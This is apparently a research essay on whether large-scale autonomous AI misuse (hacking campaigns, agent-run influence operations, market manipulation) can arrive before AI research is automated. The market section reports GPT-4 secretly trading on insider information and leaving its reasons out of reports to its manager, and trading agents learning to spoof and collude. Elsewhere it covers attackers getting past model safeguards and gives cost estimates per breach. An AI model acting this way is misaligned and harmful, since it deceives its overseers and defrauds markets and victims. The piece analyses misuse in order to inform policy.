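The September campaign cost a little over \$4 per website, and about 8% of the attempts succeeded, so each breach cost about \$50. Even at a 1% success rate, a breach would have cost about \$420, which could still be well worth it to the attacker. Google found that when criminals ran AI on stolen cloud accounts, some owners faced more than \$100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

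But the formula makes the attacker's position look stronger than it is, because some targets are much harder to breach than others. If the agents have already broken into the hundred weakest companies, the next \$5,000 may buy far fewer breaches. TrendAI's researchers wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and companies can fix such weaknesses.

Agents have therefore mainly increased the number of vulnerabilities attackers can try to exploit. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no matching rise in early November. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which describes the NCSC's annual report,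 the agency's head attributed the danger to scale, not to new ways of attacking.

A campaign like this needs much less ability than automating AI research, so it can come early. We can learn little from its arrival about how close agents are to running an operation that needs months of good decisions.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent is an AI agent that can sustain operations against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. It would have to break in, avoid detection, deal with defenders who shut off its access, and keep working towards its goal. This kind of cyber misuse best fits the late-misuse argument.

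The two strongest pieces of evidence each meet part of the definition:

| Part of the definition | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | The September campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No human help | Yes | Yes, after the launch |
| A well-defended network | Mostly, apart from the setup error and the disabled protection | Not known, though most attempts failed |
| Defenders who respond | None | Whatever each company had |
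| Weeks or months of sustained work | No, a median of about 15 hours | A few weeks in total, spread over many targets |

The September campaign lasted for weeks, but it consisted of many short tasks, not one long one.

Nobody has published a test of the full combination, so there is no direct evidence either way. In April, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and people or systems responding in real time. Running such a range for several weeks would be the best available test of the late-misuse argument. If defenders removed the Astra models from the network and the models regained access, the argument would almost entirely fail for cyberattacks.

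A rough calculation gives an idea of when such agents might arrive. Suppose an operation takes three months of connected work, or about 500 working hours for a skilled person. The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Getting from 40 to 500 takes

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{500}{40}\right) \approx 3.6$$

doublings. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would get there in about 13 months, around the beginning of 2028. At AISI's slower figure of 4.7 months it would take 17 months. These dates are for a 50% chance of success. An operation that has to work four times out of five would need another two doublings on METR's curve with $b = 1$, which takes 7 to 9 months more.

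The 500-hour figure may be much too high, because a spy who gets into a network can wait. An agent that checks in once a week for three months and otherwise does nothing might need only a few dozen hours of work, provided it keeps good notes. In that case, agents may be nearly able to do this now. On the other hand, the 40-hour figure comes mostly from software tasks in which nobody is trying to stop the agent, so an agent's time horizon against active defenders could be much shorter.

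If the estimate is roughly right, these agents would appear around when the faster forecasts expect full automation of AI research, or a little later. Unlike with mass attacks, it is uncertain which would come first.

### What is left of the argument

The claim that large-scale autonomous misuse happens only after AI has automated research looks false. The September campaign was autonomous, lasted for weeks and hit more than a thousand targets. To qualify, it must also have had effects comparable to those of a well-organised criminal group, and it probably did. Breaching a hundred companies in a few weeks would be a good result for such a group, although it isn't clear how much damage the hacker did to them. Anyone who sets a stricter standard would have to explain why no attack will meet it before research is fully automated, given how quickly the agents are improving and how little attacks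 cost.

Evidence from hacking also counts against the more modest claim that misuse and automated research become possible at about the same time. Under favourable conditions, agents could take over a hardened network while AI companies still relied on people to decide what to research. If full automation came at the end of 2027, the gap would be about a year, which is long enough for time horizons to grow about tenfold at the current pace.

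Hacking alone can't settle the claim that misuse comes too late to act on, since that depends on how quickly governments respond. They do have something to respond to, though. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and addressed it to every organisation, not only those with secrets worth stealing.

What remains is a narrower argument about long operations against defenders who fight back, which may need some of the same judgment as research.

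### Whether hacking is a special case

Supporters of the late-misuse argument can reply that hacking was always likely to come first, because it is close to programming and success is easy to check. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained the recent attacks in much the same way, telling Forlini that better coding skills had brought a "dramatic increase" in models' ability to do cybersecurity work. AISI also sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

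This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that autonomous hacking proves autonomous propaganda will follow shortly. But it does much less to defend the original argument, which used cyberattacks as one of its examples. A government waiting for a warning needs only one frightening enough kind of misuse to come early. And if easy checking explains why hacking came first, the order in which capabilities arrive depends on which tasks companies can train for, and a single missing ability explains too little of that order for the argument to hold.

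Some of the evidence, however, is consistent with a shared ability. On Zero Energy, the agents formed hypotheses and ran experiments, as AI researchers do. Claude Opus 5.5 also did well at choosing experiments in TasteVal. Those are different models on very different tasks, so this may be a coincidence. But one would also expect it if the same general ability were improving both hacking and research, and hacking needed less of it.

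## Influence campaigns run by agents

Influence campaigns fit the late-misuse argument better than hacking does. Investigators have exposed dozens of covert campaigns that used AI, but nobody has publicly identified a large one that agents planned and ran. People still choose the aims and most of the messages. However, the biggest obstacle for these campaigns has been getting anyone to pay attention, and more capable agents would only partly solve that.

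### The steps of a campaign

| Step | What AI already does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | Drafts strategies and lists of targets | Not AI skill, since the client usually knows what it wants |
| Creating personas | Invents biographies and imitates real people | Getting platforms to accept the accounts |
| Producing content | Writes thousands of articles in many languages | Very little |
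| Gaining an audience | Writes pitches to editors and helps run fake accounts | Trust, and access to outlets people already follow |
| Adapting to responses | Rewrites messages for different readers | AI judgment, and feedback that is slow and unclear |
| Avoiding removal | Varies wording and makes new accounts look established | Partly AI skill, partly shared servers and payments that link accounts |

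AI has helped most with producing content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, including one by LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to write political articles for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 300 accounts on X promoted them, but most of the articles Anthropic identified got little visible response from real readers.

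In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said AI let operators produce more and translate better but didn't help with the main challenge, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

AI can also keep up a convincing persona. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise AI was involved.

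There is much less evidence of agents adapting to events. One operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. A second program scheduled the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. This took very little human work, but videos made a month ahead can't cover news from the week they appear.

Avoiding removal depends partly on skill. LKM Company's sites were exposed because they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A more skilled agent would have staggered the articles. But the sites also shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to one operator. Hiding that connection requires separate accounts and payments as well as good planning.

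### Who made the decisions

Investigators use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far a campaign spread. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two campaign typically appears on several platforms but doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. Higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

These are some of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026:

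| Operation | What people decided | What AI did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operatives in Latin America | Targets, front organisation, false stories | Mostly reports to superiors, some forgeries | Five |
| Fake journalists run from Iran | Subjects and outlets | Polished articles and wrote pitches | Four |
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Topics and talking points | Scripts, contracts and staff assessments | Four |
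| Campaign linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | Mission and targets | Reports, profiles and testimony meant for the UN | Three |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Political line and format | Stories in automatic batches | Three |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Clients and targets | Built tools to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| MEK-linked network | Doctrine, sources and approval of content | Ran a persona and wrote posts | Two |
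| Political posts in Kenya | Topics, talking points and hashtags | Posts in batches of 50 | One |

The MEK-linked network came closest to using agents as the forecasters imagine. Its agents stored instructions in long-term memory, so they could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved the work. The Bangladeshi operation needed less supervision. It might count as autonomous misuse if judged by the share of the work done by AI, but Anthropic found no evidence that it reached a wider audience. Neither operation meets the standard for large-scale autonomous misuse.

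The operation that spread furthest, and the first that OpenAI rated Category Five, used AI mostly for office work. Its Russian operatives claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. One such event did take place, and after a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament called for an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operatives also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their reports are poor evidence of their influence.

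The Iranian operation got further with articles than with social media. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation placed nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Those followers are only a potential audience, and nobody has published how many people read the articles. The operation's social media comments got few likes, views or replies. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI has found that among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

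Most of the audience figures that investigators do have are small. A Telegram post that a Russian state-media writer produced with Claude got about 2,000 views. An earlier Russian-origin operation with an AI newsreader got about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them.

OpenAI and Anthropic can each see only what people do with their own models, but Recorded Future (2026), an outside security company, reached a similar conclusion about Iran. It found that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's tactics that year without fundamentally changing its strategy.

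These operations are weaker evidence of what the best agents could do. None of Anthropic's nine cases used its strongest public models, Fable and Mythos, and most of the operators seem to have wanted AI to write content quickly more than to run campaigns independently. A propagandist who already has a plan and a boss may not want an agent that makes its own decisions.

The US midterm elections in November 2026 show that AI can produce a large amount of political content without running the campaigns. According to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent \$187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024. People chose the messages and paid to show them, so even the deceptive ads were assisted misuse at most. An open campaign can also buy its audience without hiding where the money comes from, as a covert one must.

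### The warning about AI swarms

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect influence campaigns to become much more autonomous. Older networks of automated accounts repeated one script. In a malicious AI swarm, thousands of personas, each with its own character, would take part in communities for long periods and adapt to people's responses.

The greatest danger is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so a thousand seemingly unconnected people who agree can be more convincing than one good argument. The personas would only need to look independent. They wouldn't all have to make the same point, or even discuss politics most of the time.

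*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the term "swarm" for agents that have lasting identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to responses and pursue an influence goal with some autonomy. A set of distinct personas that people still largely direct does not qualify, and most disclosed operations are of this kind. In the most advanced swarms, agents also change their intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. No disclosed operation is known to have had agents that set new goals for the campaign.

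Agents can already do several things that Schroeder and colleagues warn about: imitate a particular person, remember instructions between sessions and write at enormous volume. It is still a projection that thousands of agents will coordinate on a real platform, learn from its users and change public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to keep steering swarms in the near term, while agents make limited adjustments.

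Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that field experiments have found little or no change in attitudes. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the agency's reliance on human labour, its crude messages and its slow pace, and AI could improve on all three. But better messages won't help much if the same 1% of users sees most of them.

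### A simulated campaign

The most detailed test of coordinated agents is a simulation in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 language-model agents the opinions of real Reddit users and let them discuss a topic for 50 rounds. The researchers then added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority.

The effect depended heavily on the topic. By the end, 35.2% of simulated people opposed capitalism, compared with 2.0% in a run without the extra agents. On abortion, the opposing share rose from 7.5% to 20.0%, but on feminism it rose from zero to only 0.5%. He and colleagues suggest that a strong consensus protects a group, but in the runs without the extra agents, support for capitalism was higher than support for feminism. The simulation leaves the differences between topics largely unexplained.

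The number of agents also mattered. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents among 200 simulated people had no detectable effect, but 40 agents, or one for every five people, did. If real communities had the same threshold, the 1,000 accounts in the Malaysian operation could sway a community of about 5,000 people but not a country. Small forums and local groups therefore look more vulnerable than national opinion.

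But a small number of agents could still have a large effect if enough people saw their posts. In a separate run with only 50 simulated people, a single agent raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone saw its posts.

When He and colleagues removed the 80 agents after 10 rounds, opinions mostly returned to where they would have been. When they did so after 30 rounds, much of the change remained, and the opposing share ended 5.5 points higher. Agents that left early enough to escape detection could therefore still have an effect. But no real people took part, and language models may give way to repeated arguments more easily than people do. The simulated users also couldn't stop using the platform, as real users can.

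### What persuasion experiments leave out

Experiments show that AI can be persuasive in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments or using a larger model mattered less. The most persuasive setup moved people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

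Opinions about candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans in which a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

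These effects are large for political persuasion, but the researchers had recruited and paid the participants to have the conversation. A campaign has to find people who are willing to talk, and its opponents can argue back. Suppose its posts reach $N$ people, a fraction $c$ of them get into a real conversation, a fraction $k$ of those change their minds, and a fraction $r$ still hold the new view a month later. The number of lasting changes is

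$$N \times c \times k \times r$$

Suppose a million people see a campaign's posts, 0.5% of them have a conversation with an agent, 10% of those change their minds, and 40% of the changes last. The campaign gains 200 people. Making the agents twice as persuasive raises this to 400. If a trusted source could get 5% of people to talk to the original agents, the campaign would gain 2,000. The figures are invented except for the 40%, which is roughly the persistence in the experiment, but the example illustrates how a very persuasive model can still run an ineffective campaign.

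The calculation leaves out false consensus, which doesn't require conversations. Someone could read a hundred comments without replying and conclude that everyone else had changed their minds. An experiment with one person and one chatbot can't measure this effect.

### Whether better research agents would help

An agent good enough to automate AI research would probably be better at adapting a campaign. Testing which message works is a kind of experiment, and AI has been improving quickly at choosing experiments. But the agent needs a result to learn from, and Schroeder and colleagues note that swarms of agents can't improve themselves without measurable feedback.

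Likes and shares are easy to count but say little about beliefs. Measuring beliefs takes surveys, and small effects need very large ones. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much answers vary and $\delta$ is the change to detect. With a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, a campaign would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change. A more capable agent could design a better survey, but it would still have to get thousands of people to answer.

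The best reason to think that better agents would matter is that gaining an audience is partly a skill. The Iranian operators got published in real outlets by sending emails and articles to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, and that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. An agent that could study hundreds of editors, write for each one and keep up the correspondence for months might place thousands of articles. Editors would presumably respond by asking unknown writers for a video call, which would help as long as agents couldn't fake one.

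Other advantages take years to build. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the radio station in the Central African Republic in 2017 and funded it. A new group of agents can't gain a station's regular listeners through skill alone. A government that owns such a station already has those listeners, but staff are one of its main constraints, and agents can do more and more of their work.

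Some of these campaigns may therefore succeed only after AI research is automated, but not for the reason given in the late-misuse argument. A covert group that starts without an audience could still be struggling then, even with excellent agents. For governments with their own media, the obstacle is more likely to be that agents lack the judgment to run a long campaign, and a bottleneck shared with AI research is most plausible there. These governments could run large campaigns earlier by leaving the difficult decisions to people, but that would be assisted misuse.

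### Whether anyone would notice

Known cases are a less complete record of influence campaigns than of cyberattacks. A company that loses data in a cyberattack will often find out, but someone whose mind was changed by a fake persona may never suspect it.

AI companies often catch campaigns early because operators use the companies' models to plan and write. Once the content is published, Anthropic has to rely on public research and other companies' data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that some operators increasingly seemed to use several models, so one company may see only a fragment of a campaign. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record at any AI company.

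The Russian operation in Latin America might have been much harder to find if its staff had written their reports without AI. In another Russian case, OpenAI traced AI-generated social media posts to a much broader operation centered on a website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that OpenAI's models hadn't written the site's content. In both cases, fairly routine use of AI exposed work that people had mostly done themselves.

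Outsiders can find campaigns without help from AI companies. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, a discussion on Schneier's blog (2025), describes how Linvill's team identified an initial set of 37 X accounts in the operation, which the research group Citizen Lab then investigated. But investigators can misjudge what they find. OpenAI first rated the operation with the AI newsreader Category Three, largely because it appeared to have partnered with British websites. Later research showed that these partnerships were probably fictional.

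A small campaign can escape notice for some time. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich told the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, that they had used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments there over several months. The moderators had not known about the experiment until then. The experiment covered only one forum, whose users expect others to challenge their views.

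A campaign that reached millions of people would be harder to hide because its posts would have to be widely visible. Investigators might still be unable to prove that agents controlled the accounts or that the posts had changed anything. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of foreign influence campaigns on public opinion as an open question, even now that AI can make them larger and better. A large campaign run by agents could therefore happen before AI research is automated but be confirmed only afterwards.

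## Market manipulation by agents

Market manipulation gives agents the quick feedback that influence campaigns lack, because prices move within seconds and profits are easy to count. In simulated markets, learning programs far too simple to do AI research have discovered several kinds of manipulation without being instructed to. A large operation in a real market also requires money, accounts and a way to evade surveillance, and there is little evidence that agents have carried one out.

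### Four ways to move a price

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) defines manipulation as practices intended to temporarily distort a security's price, regardless of its real supply, demand or value.

One way to manipulate a market is spoofing, in which a trader places orders but means to cancel them before anyone can accept them. A large fake order to buy makes demand look strong, so other traders raise their bids and the spoofer sells to them. In a pump and dump, the owner of a share spreads false or exaggerated claims about it and sells once the price has risen. Traders can also coordinate their buying to push a price up and then sell, without making any false claims. Trading programs may also learn to compete less with each other, which economists call tacit collusion because nobody makes an agreement.

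| Route | Skill | Speed | Capital | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading orders | Little | Seconds or less | Enough to make the orders believable | Fast access to an exchange |
| False information | Persuasive writing and an audience | Minutes to days | Little, if few people trade the share | A trading account and social media accounts |
| Coordinated buying and selling | Good timing, especially in getting out | Minutes to months | A lot relative to the market | Often many that look unrelated |
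| Tacit collusion | Little, but a great deal of practice | Any | Enough for the programs' trades to affect the price | Ordinary trading accounts |

Better AI helps mainly with skill. An agent that could automate AI research would still need capital and a broker willing to accept its orders. Access to markets may be getting easier, though, since some retail brokers now offer trading through AI agents. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on a House committee have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to explain its position on such services.

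### Programs that discover manipulation

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a simple trading program designed only to make a profit into a simulated stock market, and the program learned that spoofing was its best strategy. Byrd then added a second program that recognised spoofing and steered the trading program away from it. The trading program still made money, but less than it could have made by spoofing.

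In the 2025 experiment, Byrd gave a trading program control of a small language model that wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative the next post should be. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded on their overall mood. The program's only reward was the change in its portfolio's value. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, reports that the program learned to manipulate the other trader through its posts and that this raised its profit by about 50%.

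The program wasn't a very good trader without the posts. When Byrd tested it that way on later data from the same day, it lost money on average on five of nine securities. So a program may be able to profit from moving prices even if it is bad at predicting them. But this program's victim always believed the posts, and real traders are more suspicious.

Manipulation can also work without false orders or posts. In the model that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used, a trade of size $v$ permanently moves the price by

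$$f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1$$

where $\theta$ sets the strength of the effect. Because $\delta$ is below 1, one big order moves the price less than many small orders that add up to the same amount. With $\delta = 0.5$, a hundred one-share purchases raise the price ten times as much as a single hundred-share sale lowers it. If trading costs are low enough, a trader can buy slowly, sell quickly, and end up with a profit and no shares.

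The researchers gave their learning program sample data but not the equations. When volatility was moderate, the program found profitable manipulations and did better than a method that was given the right equations but had to estimate their constants. When volatility was low, the method with the equations did better. When volatility was high, neither could find a profitable manipulation.

### Collusion without communication

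*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two speculators who know an asset's true value. Other traders buy and sell at random or by habit, and a market maker sets the price. The speculators both earn more if they both hold back than if they both trade heavily on what they know, because heavy trading moves the price towards the true value. But either could earn even more in a single round by trading heavily while the other holds back.

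Each speculator was a Q-learning program, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every trade in every situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $x$ is the size of the trade, $\pi$ is the profit and $s'$ is the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.01, so each result changed the estimate slightly. The weight on future profits, $\rho$, was 0.95. The program usually made the trade with the highest value in its table, but it sometimes made a random trade instead, and did so less often as training went on.

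Each situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values for each asset and 15 possible trades, the table held 46,500 numbers. Even the small language models in Byrd's experiment had at least a billion parameters. The programs couldn't communicate and had no information indicating that they were playing against each other.

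They learned to hold back anyway. Dou and colleagues measured collusion as

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_C - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where $\pi_C$ is the programs' profit, $\pi_N$ the profit under competition and $\pi_M$ the profit of a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading, $\Delta$ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The gain was modest because even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% more.

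In such quiet markets, the programs in effect punished each other for trading heavily. Both traded cautiously if the last price had moved only moderately. If it had moved sharply, as it would when one of them traded heavily, both traded aggressively for a while.

In noisy markets, collusion came from a flaw in how the programs learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, the program gave it a low value and rarely tried it again, so the value was seldom corrected. If the trade did well through good luck, the program repeated it and learned its true value. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which raised their joint profits.

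More capable programs might therefore collude less in some markets. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier research, also suggests that better learning could sometimes make collusion harder.

The simple programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, depending on the experiment. At one round a second, that is about eight months to 1,600 years of continuous trading, so a firm would have to train them in a simulator. Newer methods can be much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that programs setting product prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about 14 hours at the same speed. In 36% of the simulations, the programs also learned punishments that made undercutting a rival for one round unprofitable.

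Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The dispute is partly about a word, since other investors lose money either way. But intent matters to whether the behavior counts as misuse. If a firm deploys a trading program in good faith and the program learns to collude, nobody has misused it. A firm that noticed the collusion and kept the program running because of it would be much closer to misuse.

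### Planning a bubble

A later study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), simulated a market where the speculators could plan ahead and some other investors bought because prices were rising. The speculators learned to buy together until there was a bubble and then sell together, again without communicating.

This is harder than trading cautiously, because each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan once the bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, it is difficult to punish whoever prevented it. The speculators overcame both problems when enough investors followed the trend.

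These were still specialised trading programs, although planning over many steps sounds more like the ability that AI research requires. None of them could have written or tested a program of its own. Goldstein (2026), presenting the work at a European Central Bank forum, described the programs' method as "coupled Q-learning", an extension of the earlier one.

These experiments are good evidence that discovering a manipulative strategy doesn't share a bottleneck with AI research, but much weaker evidence that an agent could carry out a whole manipulation. The researchers built markets in which manipulation could be profitable, supplied the accounts and let the programs fail millions of times without losing real money. A real manipulator gets far fewer attempts, loses money on the failed ones and has to avoid the police.

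### Language models as traders

Agents based on language models can do things the simple programs can't, such as read company news, write to investors and look for markets with weak surveillance. So far they have mostly traded poorly in public tests. Ren and colleagues describe a contest, Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money over a short season. In another test, only one of nine models made a profit over 24 trading days, but the S&P 500 share index fell 6.9% in that time. Newer models may do better, and neither test measured whether the models could manipulate a price.

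Some models have broken the rules in experiments. In one that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it inside information that was illegal to use. GPT-4 used the information in most runs and usually left its reason for the trade out of its reports to its manager. Even the strongest warning against illegal trading didn't quite eliminate this. In a simulated auction, sellers run by language models colluded much more when they could message each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) warns that a few colluding agents could have an outsized effect on prices.

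As more investors use agents, manipulators can also aim false information at the agents. Ren and colleagues report on a system that wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how a trading agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. A manipulator who can do this doesn't need to reach a large human audience, which is the main obstacle for most influence campaigns.

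### Recorded cases and supervision

Recent enforcement cases involve a more familiar kind of crime, investment fraud that used AI as bait and didn't need a working agent. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (September 2026) reported that hundreds of small investors had lost more than \$15 million in fake AI trading schemes. In one of the cases, the SEC alleges that two shell entities impersonated advisers at well-known firms in WhatsApp groups and took \$12.5 million from over 300 people. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that the AI trading signals they advertised never existed.

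The studies and enforcement cases reviewed here, up to December 5, 2026, include no confirmed large manipulation of a real market by autonomous agents. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. Ren and colleagues note that no single firm's records can show whether agents at different firms are coordinating, and that few studies observe agents trading together in live markets. Goldstein also says a lack of data limits research on real markets.

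Investigators would have trouble even with good records. On a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, the best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2%. Language models don't yet solve surveillance either. In *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of trading and market surveillance, the best language model was worse at spotting suspicious activity than a detector trained for the task.

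The rules are also incomplete. The model risk guidance that US bank supervisors issued in April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others, so the firm is to blame if its agent misbehaves. It is less clear what happens when a law requires intent and no person had any, a question the lawyer Joseph Hall raises in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*.

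### Whether competition removes the edge

Narayanan's point that an AI has no edge if everyone else has a copy applies especially well to markets. A manipulator has to fool other traders and evade the exchange's surveillance. If the traders and the exchange have equally good agents, a trick that worked last year may lose money now.

Ren and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted the next day's share returns from headlines, but the predictions became less useful as more people used such models. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, collusion among speculators generally weakened as their number rose from two to nine.

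So there may be no fixed level of ability at which manipulation becomes possible. In the earlier invented example of warning times, the best agents had a time horizon of 40 hours that doubled every 4 months, and they reached the 160 hours that misuse required in month 8. Suppose instead that defenders' improvements make the required horizon double every $e$ months. If $H_0$ is the agents' starting horizon, $H_M$ the horizon required at the start and $d$ the agents' doubling time, the agents catch up after

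$$t = \frac{\log_2(H_M/H_0)}{1/d - 1/e}$$

months. If the requirement doubles every 8 months, they catch up in month 16, the same month in which research was automated in that example. If it doubles every 4 months, they never do.

But defenders don't improve equally fast in every market. A big exchange can afford the best surveillance, while a small cryptocurrency may have almost none. Small markets are also cheaper to move. If shifting a price takes a tenth of a day's trading, a manipulator needs \$500 million for a stock that trades \$5 billion a day, but only \$5,000 for a token that trades \$50,000. The possible profit is smaller too, so a large operation would have to repeat the manipulation in hundreds of markets. Agents are well suited to that, and they could tolerate many failures, as in the September hacking campaign.

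Slow surveillance helps manipulators in any market. If a pump and dump lasts an afternoon and an investigation takes months, the exchange's agents have to recognise it while it is happening. Evidence gathered afterwards may help convict somebody, but it won't undo the trades and may not recover the money.

Equally capable agents may not protect each other from manipulation. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can work well with naive traders if the traders' errors are independent, but that agents running the same model may make the same errors. A manipulator who found one piece of fake news that fooled a popular model could fool many investors at once.

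Agents could therefore manipulate small, poorly watched markets well before AI research is fully automated. The argument that dangerous misuse comes only after that point is more plausible for large markets, where a manipulator would need better agents than the trading firms have, and criminals will often get the best models later than those firms do.

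## Who gets the capability first

The late-misuse argument depends on AI companies having capable agents before malicious people do, and using them on AI research first. Companies having them first is almost true by definition, because their staff can run a new model before anyone outside can. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using new models in their work before release, which supports the claim about early use in research. Whether automated AI research comes before dangerous misuse then depends on how long the head start lasts. In 2026 it has mostly been between a few weeks and about eight months.

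### From internal use to criminal use

A new model spends its first weeks or months inside the company that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. The period now seems to be shorter. OpenAI gave outside testers three weeks with GPT-5, although its own staff may have had the model for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

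Some models then go to selected customers. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and didn't plan a general release, because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

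After a public release, criminals can sign up like anyone else, and only the company's safeguards can stop them from misusing the model. The hacker behind the September campaign used Claude Code despite them. If the safeguards hold, an attacker can wait for a developer anywhere to release a comparable open-weight model.

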